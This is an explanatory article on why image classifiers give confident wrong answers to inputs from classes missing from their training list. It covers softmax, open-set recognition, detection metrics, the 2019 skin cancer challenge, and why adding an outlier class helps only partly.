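# Classifiers and unlisted classes: why they give confident wrong answers and why an outlier class only partly helps

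## What happens when a classifier meets something that is not on its list?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, or classes. Its designers list the classes, collect labelled examples of each, and adjust the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs for computer vision research, has 20 object classes. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a far larger collection, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats each set of classes as a separate task. A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of the K classes on its training list.

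Suppose a hospital has a classifier that labels brain scans as glioma (a tumour of the brain's supporting cells), meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) or pituitary tumour (a tumour of the gland at the brain's base). A patient comes in with a brain abscess, a pocket of pus caused by an infection. The infection needs prompt treatment, but the classifier will report one of the three tumours because it has no other output.

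The arithmetic of the last step makes this unavoidable. A neural network turns the scan into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Suppose the abscess scan produces logits of 4 for glioma, 1 for meningioma and 0 for pituitary tumour. Softmax takes their exponentials, about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by the sum, 58.3, to give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest is the softmax confidence. The three probabilities always sum to 100%, which leaves no share for a fourth possibility. If the three logits were equal, each tumour would get a third, and the program would still print one of the three names. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that softmax "by construction cannot return *none of the known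 classes*".

Geometrically, training divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, with no gaps between them. A picture of a sandwich therefore lands in some region even if the classifier has no sandwich class. Confidence is low near the borders between regions, but the picture often lands away from them. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, note that networks in many cases label an unknown object as a known class with high confidence.

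The abscess patient is an unmodelled event, meaning a real occurrence that produces inputs that fit no class on the model's list. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives two reasons why no list is ever long enough to cover every such event. First, nobody can enumerate everything that might matter. The stock example is that a car will start only if, among countless other conditions, there is no potato in its tail pipe. Second, a model of everything would be a bad idea even if someone could write it down, because error grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data. The hospital could add classes for abscesses, cysts, haemorrhages and so on, but each would need its own labelled scans, and the rarest diseases have the fewest scans.

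### Other inputs that cause trouble

Other kinds of input also cause classifiers to make errors, but need different remedies. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast, a glioma will look unlike those in the training set, but it is still a glioma, and the right answer is on the list. Researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and label stays the same. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the usual causes in medical imaging as differences in image quality, scanning protocol, viewing angle and patient group. The abscess is a case of semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this by the labels, as a shift in which the test classes do not overlap with the training classes and so had zero probability in training.

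A good system should reject the abscess and correctly name the glioma from the new scanner. A detector that rejected both would be safe in a sense, but of little use to a hospital whose equipment differs from that used for the training data. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) sets a more sensible target for images of tissue samples. The system should always detect the unlisted class, and it should either classify shifted images of listed classes correctly or flag the ones the model gets wrong.

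Papers use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) differently. Broadly, an OOD input is one from a source other than the one that produced the training data. The new scanner's images fit that definition, and the medical survey counts them as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts them as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier ought to be able to handle them, and uses OOD only for new classes. Most research on OOD detection is about unlisted classes, but a reader comparing two results has to check which definition each one uses.

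In borderline cases, a model might reasonably split its probability between two classes. For example, a meningioma that grows close to the pituitary gland can look much like a pituitary tumour. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection", where a model abstains because it cannot reliably predict the answer for similar inputs, from "novelty rejection", where it abstains because the input is too unlike anything in the training data. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes a similar distinction with the phrase "uncertain is not unknown". More training data does not always resolve ambiguity, since the image may lack the information needed to tell the classes apart. A split probability is a fair warning of a borderline case, but a much poorer warning of an unlisted condition such as an abscess, which may produce no split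 at all.

Finally, an attacker can alter a glioma scan so slightly that a radiologist would notice nothing, yet the model's answer changes to meningioma. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Here too the right answer is on the list, but the difficulty comes from a person who searched for the model's weak points, whereas the abscess turned up during ordinary hospital work. Hendrickx and colleagues classify adversarial examples as novelty, together with broken sensors and gradual drift in the data. That grouping is useful for deciding when a model should abstain, but less useful for deciding what to fix, since adding a class would not repair a broken sensor.

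### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues divide all possible classes into three groups. The known classes are the ones the model should recognise, here the three tumours. The known unknowns are classes the model should reject and has seen examples of in training. If the designers train the model on scans of strokes as examples to reject, for instance by putting them in an extra "outlier class", then strokes are known unknowns. The unknown unknowns are all the other classes the model should reject, which have no examples in the training data. There are infinitely many classes to reject, so any collection of known unknowns is only a small sample of them.

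A class is "unknown" here if it is missing from the training data, even if people know about it. The hospital's designers may know all about abscesses, but if they left them out of training, abscesses are unknown unknowns for the model. Likewise, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues observe in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that researchers know the "unknown" classes in a test and hold them back from training. A test can therefore cover only the unknown classes that somebody thought to collect.

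The terms come from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns", and authors have adapted them in different ways. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds a fourth group, "unknown known classes", for which the model has no training examples but has some side-information, such as a list of attributes. Dietterich uses "known unknowns" for uncertainties that a system can reason about explicitly, such as which of three listed diseases a patient has, and "unknown unknowns" for whatever the system's models leave out.

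Unlisted inputs also differ in how hard they are to spot. A near OOD input closely resembles the known classes, and a far OOD input plainly differs from them. An abscess is near because it can look like a glioma on a scan, while a knee X-ray is far and a holiday photograph is farther still. Definitions vary between papers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) bases the distinction on closeness in meaning. In *COOkeD*, near inputs differ from the training data only in their class, while far inputs also differ markedly in visual style.

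The difference matters when reading results because a detector that rejects every holiday photograph may still miss most abscesses. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that compares detection methods, reports a complaint that earlier tests often used easy OOD datasets, on which a method could do well by picking up superficial differences between two collections of images.

### How researchers score a detector

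Nearly all detectors use a threshold. They score each input, with higher scores for inputs that look more like the known classes, then accept inputs that score at or above the threshold and reject the rest. The softmax confidence is the simplest such score. A higher threshold rejects more abscesses, but also more genuine tumours.

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 100 tumour scans and 100 abscess scans. The engineers set the cut-off so that 95 of the tumour scans pass. Most papers count a known input as a "positive", so the true positive rate (TPR) is 95%. If 40 of the abscess scans also pass, the false positive rate (FPR) is 40%, which the paper will report as an "FPR at 95% TPR" of 40%. A lower FPR is better. Calling known inputs positives can confuse medical readers, who usually take a positive to mean a detected problem. Here, a false positive is an abscess that the system has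 let through as a tumour. Some authors, including Dietterich, treat the novel inputs as the positives instead.

The other common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers try every possible cut-off and plot the TPR that each one gives against its FPR. The area is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random OOD input, so guessing would give 50%. Suppose five tumour scans score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two abscess scans score 0.85 and 0.50. Three of the tumour scans score higher than the first abscess scan, and all five score higher than the second. The tumour scan therefore scores higher in eight of the ten possible tumour-abscess pairs, and the AUROC is 80%.

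*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that AUROC summarises performance over all cut-offs, while FPR at 95% TPR describes performance at one. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore behave quite differently at the cut-off a hospital would choose. Neither measure reflects how rare the unlisted inputs are. If 980 of 1,000 patients have one of the three tumours and 20 have an abscess, then at the rates above the system rejects 49 tumour scans (5% of 980) and 12 abscess scans, and lets the other 8 abscesses through. About four in five of the 61 rejected scans a doctor reviews will show one of the three tumours.

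### Early history

Machines that could decline to classify an input predate modern machine learning. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) recounts that ERMA, an early reader of magnetic-ink characters, rejected a character when no class matched clearly better than the rest. Soon after ERMA, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) supplied the theory for printed characters degraded by wear and noise, with one channel per character and a further "rejection channel". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the modern form of Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its highest class probability is below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for a refusal and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. If λ is 0.1, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But Chow's analysis assumed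 that every character belonged to a listed class, so it did not cover letters from another alphabet, for example. Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University met this problem with a classifier for stream insects, which ecologists count to monitor the health of rivers. The classifier sorted specimens into 54 groups and did well on its test set, but real net samples also contained leaves, twigs and other species, all of which it was bound to misclassify. When the group tried rejecting low-confidence answers, the best trade-off still rejected more than 20% of the listed insects and accepted the same share of the novel objects. Dietterich (2024) dates that estimate to 2011 and judges the classifier unusable without a solution to what the 2017 article called the "open category" problem. The task became known as open-set recognition, which means naming inputs from known classes and rejecting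 all others. In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues gave what they believed was its first formal definition, though face recognition researchers were already using the term. Under their definition, a classifier should keep both its training errors and its "open space risk" low. Open space risk is the share of the region assigned to a class that lies far from any training example.

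## What do tumour classifiers do with patients who have other diseases?

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the unsuitable images a hospital's classifier can receive into three kinds. Some have nothing to do with the task, like a knee X-ray sent to a program that reads chest X-rays. Others show the right body part but are blurred, underexposed or taken from the wrong angle, like a side view sent to a program designed for front views. The rest are properly taken images of the right body part that show a condition missing from the training data, as with the brain abscess.

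Unseen conditions were by far the hardest to detect. Cao and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on 10 of the 14 findings in a public collection and held back the other four: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. They gave each detector examples of one of the four before testing it on the other three. Many detectors could identify the unrelated and badly prepared images, but none did significantly better than chance on the unseen conditions.

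### The 2019 skin cancer challenge

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a contest that tested programs on skin conditions missing from the training images. The pictures came from dermatoscopes, magnifying lenses that remove glare from the skin's surface. ISIC (2019) gave entrants 25,331 training images in eight classes. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are cancers. A fourth class, actinic keratosis, is a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. The other four (moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions) are generally harmless.

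The test had 8,238 images and a ninth possible answer, "None of the others". Entrants knew that this would be the correct answer for some test images, but the organisers supplied no examples. There were 2,047 such images, a quarter of the test set, according to Ma, Han and Liu (2026), *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Most showed scars or inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. The rest showed infections, other benign growths, and normal variants such as patches of darker or paler skin.

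Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions based on the images alone. The organisers analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). The median submission got about 1% of the unlisted images right, compared with 65% of melanomas and 84% of moles. The top 25 algorithms averaged 11% on the unlisted images, which Combalia and colleagues liken to chance, since a program picking blindly among nine answers would be right one time in nine. That comparison is a little harsh. The same algorithms answered "none of the others" for only 1.8% of moles and 2.8% of melanomas, so they were not using it at random. But they also gave that answer for 8.1% of squamous cell carcinomas, almost as often as for the unlisted images.

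The algorithm that won the contest got 1.6% of the unlisted images right. It could still win because the organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares an algorithm gets right in each class. The unlisted images made up a quarter of the test but counted for only a ninth of the score. The winner scored 63.6% overall, which means it averaged about 71% on the eight listed classes. Before the contest, its team had measured 72.5% on its own held-out images, all from listed classes, so the ninth class can account for nearly the whole drop to 63.6%.

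Harder images of listed diseases lowered the scores more than unlisted diseases did. The median submission's balanced accuracy was 68% on test images from Vienna, which came from an older and tidier benchmark. On images from Barcelona, which the organisers chose to resemble everyday practice, it was 49% for the listed classes alone and 42% with the unlisted diseases included. Balanced accuracy limits how much any one class can lower the score, so the drop from unlisted diseases would be larger in a clinic with many eczema patients.

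### How the teams tried to fill the ninth class

The winning team built its own outlier class. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team collected 353 images of healthy skin, warts, cysts, angiomas (small growths of blood vessels) and other benign changes. The team added these to the eight main classes as a ninth, hoping the networks would assign it anything that did not fit the other eight. The training images therefore included warts and cysts (known unknowns), but presumably not eczema, psoriasis or scars (unknown unknowns), which the team does not mention and which dominated the test. The team could not check how well its ninth class worked, because it did not know whether its images resembled the organisers' ninth class and so left them out of its internal tests.

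The networks did learn something from the extra images. On the official test, their ninth-class probability had an AUROC of 77.5%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the algorithm answers with the most probable class, and the ninth was hardly ever the most probable. (The 1.6% comes from Combalia and colleagues; Gessert and colleagues give 0.3%, from a different calculation.) Accepting the ninth class at a lower probability would have caught more unlisted images, but the team would have needed examples of the real ninth class to choose a sensible cut-off, and no entrant had any.

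A second part of the contest let programs use the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. With this extra information, the AUROC of the winners' outlier class fell to 61.2%, and the share of unlisted images it caught fell to zero. The team's outlier training images had no patient records. To keep the networks from using a missing record to identify outliers, the team had randomly blanked some of the records for its other training images. Gessert and colleagues conclude that the networks still learned to associate missing records with the outlier class.

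A larger and more varied set of outliers did no better. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021) took its outliers from SD-198, a collection of 6,584 photographs covering 198 skin conditions, after removing the eight listed classes. The combined model scored 63.4% overall, almost the same as the contest winner, but its sensitivity to the unlisted class was 0.00 and its AUROC 63.8%. One possible reason is that SD-198 consists of ordinary photographs from cameras and phones, while most of the listed training images came from dermatoscopes. A network could separate the two by the style of the picture without learning anything about disease. That would not work in the test, where the unlisted images also came from dermatoscopes. This explanation is a guess, but it matches what happened with the missing patient records. Steppan and Hanke call the approach "far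 from optimal", though it worked better than a threshold on the model's output.

The third-placed team, Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019, *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*), used no outside images. The organisers had told entrants that the outlier class contained only images of skin, and the team at first took this to mean skin without a lesion. They cut 1,239 patches of clear skin out of the training images and trained a network to tell skin from lesions. The network was 99% accurate on the team's own test patches, but it flagged only 45 of the 8,238 contest images. Even if all 45 flags were right, it found only 2% of the unlisted images.

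Their other method used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. They expected a model shown something unfamiliar to spread its probability over several classes. The first version flagged many genuine lesions, because the model also split its probability between lookalikes such as moles and melanomas. Pacheco and colleagues added a check to allow for such pairs, after which the method flagged 579 or 944 images, depending on which group of networks supplied the probabilities. They had no labels for the test images, so they could not say how many of the flags were correct. Even the larger number is less than half of 2,047.

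### Which diseases did the algorithms name instead?

The top 25 algorithms classed 47.1% of the unlisted images as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. For 2,047 images that comes to about 960 false cancers. The mistakes depended on what the patient really had, as the averages from Combalia and colleagues show:

| True condition | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Any of the three cancers | "None of the others" (correct) |
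| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scar | 44% | 8.2% | 4.8% | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variant | 13% | 31% | 8.6% | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growth | 28% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 39% | 11% |
| Infection | 12% | 7.4% | 11% | 30% | 14% |

Combalia and colleagues attribute the false diagnoses of basal cell carcinoma to colour. Scars, inflamed skin and the benign growths in the test were mostly pink, like basal cell carcinomas. Two of their other results fit this explanation. The algorithms mistook 24% of moles and 27% of melanomas for basal cell carcinoma when these lacked their usual brown pigment. They also classified normal variants, which include patches of unusually dark skin, as melanoma more often than as anything else. Pinkness is a good clue for choosing among the eight listed classes, since few of the others are pink, but it is misleading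 when many patients have other pink conditions, such as eczema.

If a doctor follows the program, each false cancer diagnosis could lead to a needless biopsy of a harmless scar or rash, and the patient would worry about cancer while waiting for the result. Combalia and colleagues warn that 47% of the benign unlisted lesions might have been biopsied for this reason. Their count leaves out the 15% that the algorithms called actinic keratosis, although some of those patients might also have been treated unnecessarily. If the program calls eczema a mole, nobody takes a biopsy, but the eczema may go untreated. The most dangerous errors involved listed diseases. The same algorithms labelled 14% of melanomas as moles, and a doctor who trusted that answer would leave a cancer in place.

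Dermatologists found the unlisted images difficult too. Eighteen specialists, all with at least two years of regular dermatoscope use, gave 2,460 ratings on 1,269 of the test images. They first practised on images from the training set, so they, like the algorithms, saw no examples of the ninth class beforehand. They got 26% of the unlisted images right. In this comparison the algorithms averaged 6% and the top three only 1%. (The 6% is an average over all the algorithms, which is why it differs from the 11% for the best 25.)

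The top three algorithms did much better than the specialists on several listed diseases. They recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas against the specialists' 70%, 83% of actinic keratoses against 43%, and 76% of moles against 56%. In a typical round of 30 images, five of them showing unlisted diseases, the best algorithm got about 19 right and the specialists about 16. A hospital that compared only these totals would choose the algorithm without learning that it misses nearly every unlisted disease.

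### Lymphoma in a search for breast cancer

Pathologists examine the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients for metastases, the deposits that a spreading cancer leaves. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens, 2020) trained networks to tell these metastases from normal lymph node tissue, then tested the networks on lymph nodes containing lymphoma, a cancer of the immune cells that live there. Both possible answers would be harmful, since "normal" misses the lymphoma and "metastasis" names the wrong cancer.

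Linmans and colleagues added no third class. They measured how uncertain each network was and tested how well the uncertainty separated lymphoma from the two familiar kinds of tissue. Their conference slides, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*, give both of the usual measures:

| Method | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 84.2% | 45.2% |
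| One network run repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) | 88.3% | 48.3% |
| Ten separately trained networks | 86.8% | 43.4% |
| One network with ten output branches (the authors' design) | 91.7% | 28.9% |

Even the best method let through 28.9% of the lymphoma. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the interval for that figure (12.0% to 46.2%) overlaps the ordinary network's (25.1% to 65.4%). Monte Carlo dropout had a better AUROC than the ordinary network but let slightly more lymphoma through.

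All four AUROCs are higher than the skin contest winner's 77.5%, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. For example, the lymphoma researchers tested only whether a score could separate the two groups, whereas the skin algorithms had to give an answer without any examples for setting a cut-off.

A classifier can be uncertain because a slide's stain is unfamiliar, even when the disease is not. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* (2020) describes a program that distinguishes follicular lymphoma from a benign enlargement of the lymph node. In one experiment, its developers trained it only on slides from their own centre. It ranked that centre's validation slides perfectly (an AUROC of 100%), but its AUROC fell to between 63% and 69% on slides from other centres, which stain tissue differently. A cut-off on uncertainty that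 rejected at most 10% of the original centre's slides rejected more than half of those from other centres. These rejections were useful because the program performed poorly on those slides, but a pathologist could not tell from a rejection alone whether the disease or the stain was unfamiliar.

### What has changed since 2019

Skin classifiers have become much better at identifying the diseases they are trained to recognise. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) presents PanDerm, a foundation model first trained on a large and varied collection of images and then adapted to many separate tasks. PanDerm had the best results on all 28 benchmarks its developers tried, and it outperformed clinicians at detecting early melanoma. It often needed only 5% to 10% of the labelled images that such tasks usually require, which could make it easier to add rare diseases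 to a classifier's list. Other researchers have trained dermatology models on many labelled outlier diseases, as described below with the other outlier-class experiments.

In 2026 Julien Anriot and colleagues published a test of PanDerm in *JAMA Dermatology*. The researchers deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions among the 1,117 cases and kept the uneven picture quality of routine practice. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives the results for 652 physicians and three AI systems. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience chose the correct diagnosis from nine categories 74.2% of the time. The version of PanDerm that used only dermatoscope images scored 72.2%, compared with 65.9% for the average physician, 59.1% for physicians with less than a year's experience and 56.7% for an older type of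 network.

PanDerm did even better at the simpler task of separating benign from malignant lesions. It correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign, against 65% for the physicians, although the most experienced dermatologists missed the fewest cancers. Anriot and colleagues designed their study to measure diagnostic accuracy rather than the rejection of unlisted diseases, so it gives no firm reason to expect the same 94% for scars and eczema. If that rate did hold, it would prevent most of the needless biopsies implied by the 2019 results.

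Some of PanDerm's errors came from listed diseases shown in unfamiliar kinds of photographs or on unfamiliar parts of the body. A second version, which also used ordinary photographs and patient information, did worse, at 66.3%. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the model had trained on close-up photographs, while the test used more distant and cluttered ones. The researchers also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the hands and feet, and suggested that public training sets contain too few melanomas from those areas. Although melanoma is a listed class, a melanoma on the sole of the foot may differ from the model's training images nearly as much as an unlisted disease does.

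Researchers still use the 2019 test. Ma and colleagues trained a newer type of network on the eight listed classes and labelled an image "unknown" if its highest class probability was below 60%. They report 70.2% accuracy on the test set, up from 56.0% for a plain network of the same type. However, overall accuracy is a weak guide to what happens to patients with unlisted diseases. Three quarters of the test images belong to listed classes, so a program that never answered "unknown" could in principle score 75%. Ma and colleagues measured the contribution of each of their later improvements using only validation images from the eight listed classes. Their rule also depends on the highest probability falling below 60% for unlisted diseases, but closed-set classifiers often give one of the listed classes a high probability anyway.

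## Why is a model confident about something it has never seen?

A doctor who reads "glioma, 93.6%" on the abscess scan will probably take it as the chance that the patient has a glioma. It is really the chance of a glioma given that the patient has one of the three tumours on the list. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) puts this condition into its notation, with the network's output as p(y | x, y ∈ F), where x is the image, y its class and F the set of familiar classes. One rule connects the two chances:

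P(glioma | scan) = P(glioma | scan, one of the three tumours) × P(one of the three tumours | scan)

Softmax gives only the first factor, the probability of a glioma if the scan shows one of the three tumours. If the second factor, the probability that the scan shows one of those tumours at all, were 10%, the patient's chance of having a glioma would be about 9.4%. The classifier has no estimate of the second factor and could not have learned one, because every training scan showed one of the three tumours and the factor was therefore always 1.

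### Only the gaps between logits count

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of any two probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). The abscess scan's logits were 4, 1 and 0. Glioma's logit is 3 higher than meningioma's, which makes glioma exp(3), or about 20, times as probable. Suppose another scan produces logits of −6, −9 and −10. If a logit measures the evidence for a class, this scan shows hardly any evidence for any of the tumours, but glioma still gets 93.6% because the differences are the same.

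Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling the first set to 8, 2 and 0 makes glioma about 400 times as probable as meningioma and raises the confidence to 99.7%.

Researchers noticed the problem early. According to Dhamija and colleagues, it was Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, who pointed out that softmax can give a class a high score when its logit is very low. Their remedy was to add a constant, exp(α), to the sum in the denominator. It acts as an extra class whose logit is always α, and they interpreted it as "none of the above". During training it also penalises the network when the correct class has a logit below α. Here is what it would do to the three sets of logits if α were 0:

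| Logits | Glioma, ordinary softmax | Glioma, with the constant | "None of the above" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| −6, −9, −10 | 93.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 8, 2, 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.03% |

The constant works well for the second scan but does almost nothing for the first, the abscess. It can only help if unlisted inputs produce low logits.

The second scan is also slightly artificial. Training usually starts with small weights and penalises large ones, which tends to keep the logits centred near zero. A network trained this way would be more likely to produce the same 93.6% from logits of 2.3, −0.7 and −1.7. The value of the top logit can therefore carry some information in practice, even though softmax discards it, and several of the scores in the next section use it.

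### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network, a common type of network, eventually pushes its confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is simply a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means the line cannot re-enter one it has left. Since there are finitely many of them, the line must end up in a region that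 stretches to infinity and stay there. From then on the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds that region's weights for the class and aₖ is its constant. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls further and further ahead as α grows, and softmax turns the widening gap into a probability that approaches 1. If the three tumour logits in the last region were 0.4α, 0.1α and 0, then α = 10 would give the familiar 93.6%, α = 20 would give 99.7% and α = 30 would give 99.99%.

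The theorem requires the logits to be piecewise linear functions of the input, which allows for convolutions, pooling and leaky ReLUs but not every network design. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because their logits would never separate. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem covers "almost any" input because it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the highest logit. Most importantly here, the input must be free to grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out.

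Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the permitted range of pixel values, at least 98.7% still got a confidence above 95%, so a meaningless image can get very high confidence even when it is a valid input. Not all classifiers have this flaw. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from all of those examples.

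None of this explains why the model is confident about the abscess. The theorem concerns inputs very far from the training data, but the abscess scan is close to that data. It has the same range of brightness as the tumour scans and looks much like some of them.

### Why confidence is still some help

A model's confidence often falls as real pictures become less like its training data. The digit network of Hein and colleagues averaged 99% confidence on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs. This is roughly the desired behaviour, but it doesn't fit well with much of the literature. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects published complaints about softmax going back to 2016, including that it can reliably capture only the ambiguity between known classes.

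If that were strictly true, softmax confidence would detect unfamiliar inputs no better than guessing. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that its AUROC on common benchmarks ranges from 75% to 99%, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. They give two reasons why softmax confidence works this well.

The way a network arranges its classes can limit its confidence on unfamiliar images. The last layer before the logits represents each image as a list of numbers called features, and each class corresponds to a direction in feature space. Training tends to spread these directions evenly, about 120 degrees apart for three classes, which leaves a large zone of low confidence near the centre and along the borders between classes. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the directions in various arrangements,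 training the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits, and then showing it clothing. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but only the evenly spread directions and those the network learned itself gave a high AUROC for telling digits from clothing.

The other reason is that a deep network acts as a filter. Training strips out whatever does not help to tell the known classes apart, so an unrelated picture tends to produce weak features, or an odd combination of them. Either will usually lower the confidence. Pearce and colleagues condense this into one formula:

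confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(1/(K − 1) + f))]

Here s is the overall strength of the features. The familiarity f is 1 if their pattern points exactly along a class direction, and lower otherwise. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes evenly spread directions and equal scores for all the losing classes. With three classes, the model is 99.5% confident about a scan with s = 4 and f = 1. Halving the strength lowers this to 90.9%, and a less familiar pattern (f = 0.5) lowers it further to 78.7%. With no features, each class gets a third.

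To see the filter at work, the same researchers shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black and white pixels and trained a network on them. They then generated more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits.

Pearce and colleagues also measured why softmax confidence fails. They trained networks on each of five image collections in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC using entropy, a measure closely related to softmax confidence, was 88.4%, or 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of those points to unfamiliar inputs that land in high-confidence regions away from the training data, together with known inputs that are ambiguous. They attribute the other 7.4 points to feature overlap, where a known and an unknown image end up with the same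 features. The 7.4-point figure may be too high, because it is the error that remained after the researchers fitted a statistical model to the features, and a better model might have left less.

Most of these pairings used unrelated datasets, such as clothing images given to a network trained on digits. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar input, and feature overlap is the reason to expect this. An abscess is much more likely to share features with a glioma than a shoe is with a handwritten 7. The chest X-ray study described earlier found the same contrast between unrelated images and unseen conditions.

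### Inputs that resemble a known class

Suppose the tumour network has learned that gliomas grow within the brain's tissue, meningiomas on its surface and pituitary tumours at its base. Position alone might then separate the three classes well, with a few details of shape and brightness to settle the difficult cases. An abscess within the brain's tissue is in the right position for a glioma and may have the right shape and brightness too. A radiologist might look for signs of infection, but the network has no feature for those, because none of its training scans showed an infection and such a feature would not have reduced its errors. An abscess that matches a glioma in position, shape and brightness therefore has every feature the network uses to recognise one.

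A classifier has no reason to learn features that don't help separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only on cars and trucks, which has no reason to learn what sets dogs apart. If a dog happens to match some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck. The researchers then trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because the network had no need to learn what distinguishes them. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

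The more a new category resembles a known one, the more likely a classifier is to make a confident mistake. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It seems to have happened when the 2019 skin cancer algorithms mistook pink scars for basal cell carcinoma.

In 2022, Dietterich's group proposed the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that a standard classifier detects new objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of features. A new object usually activates fewer of the features that count in favour of any known class, so its highest logit drops. If it activates enough of them, the logit stays high and the classifier treats the object as known.

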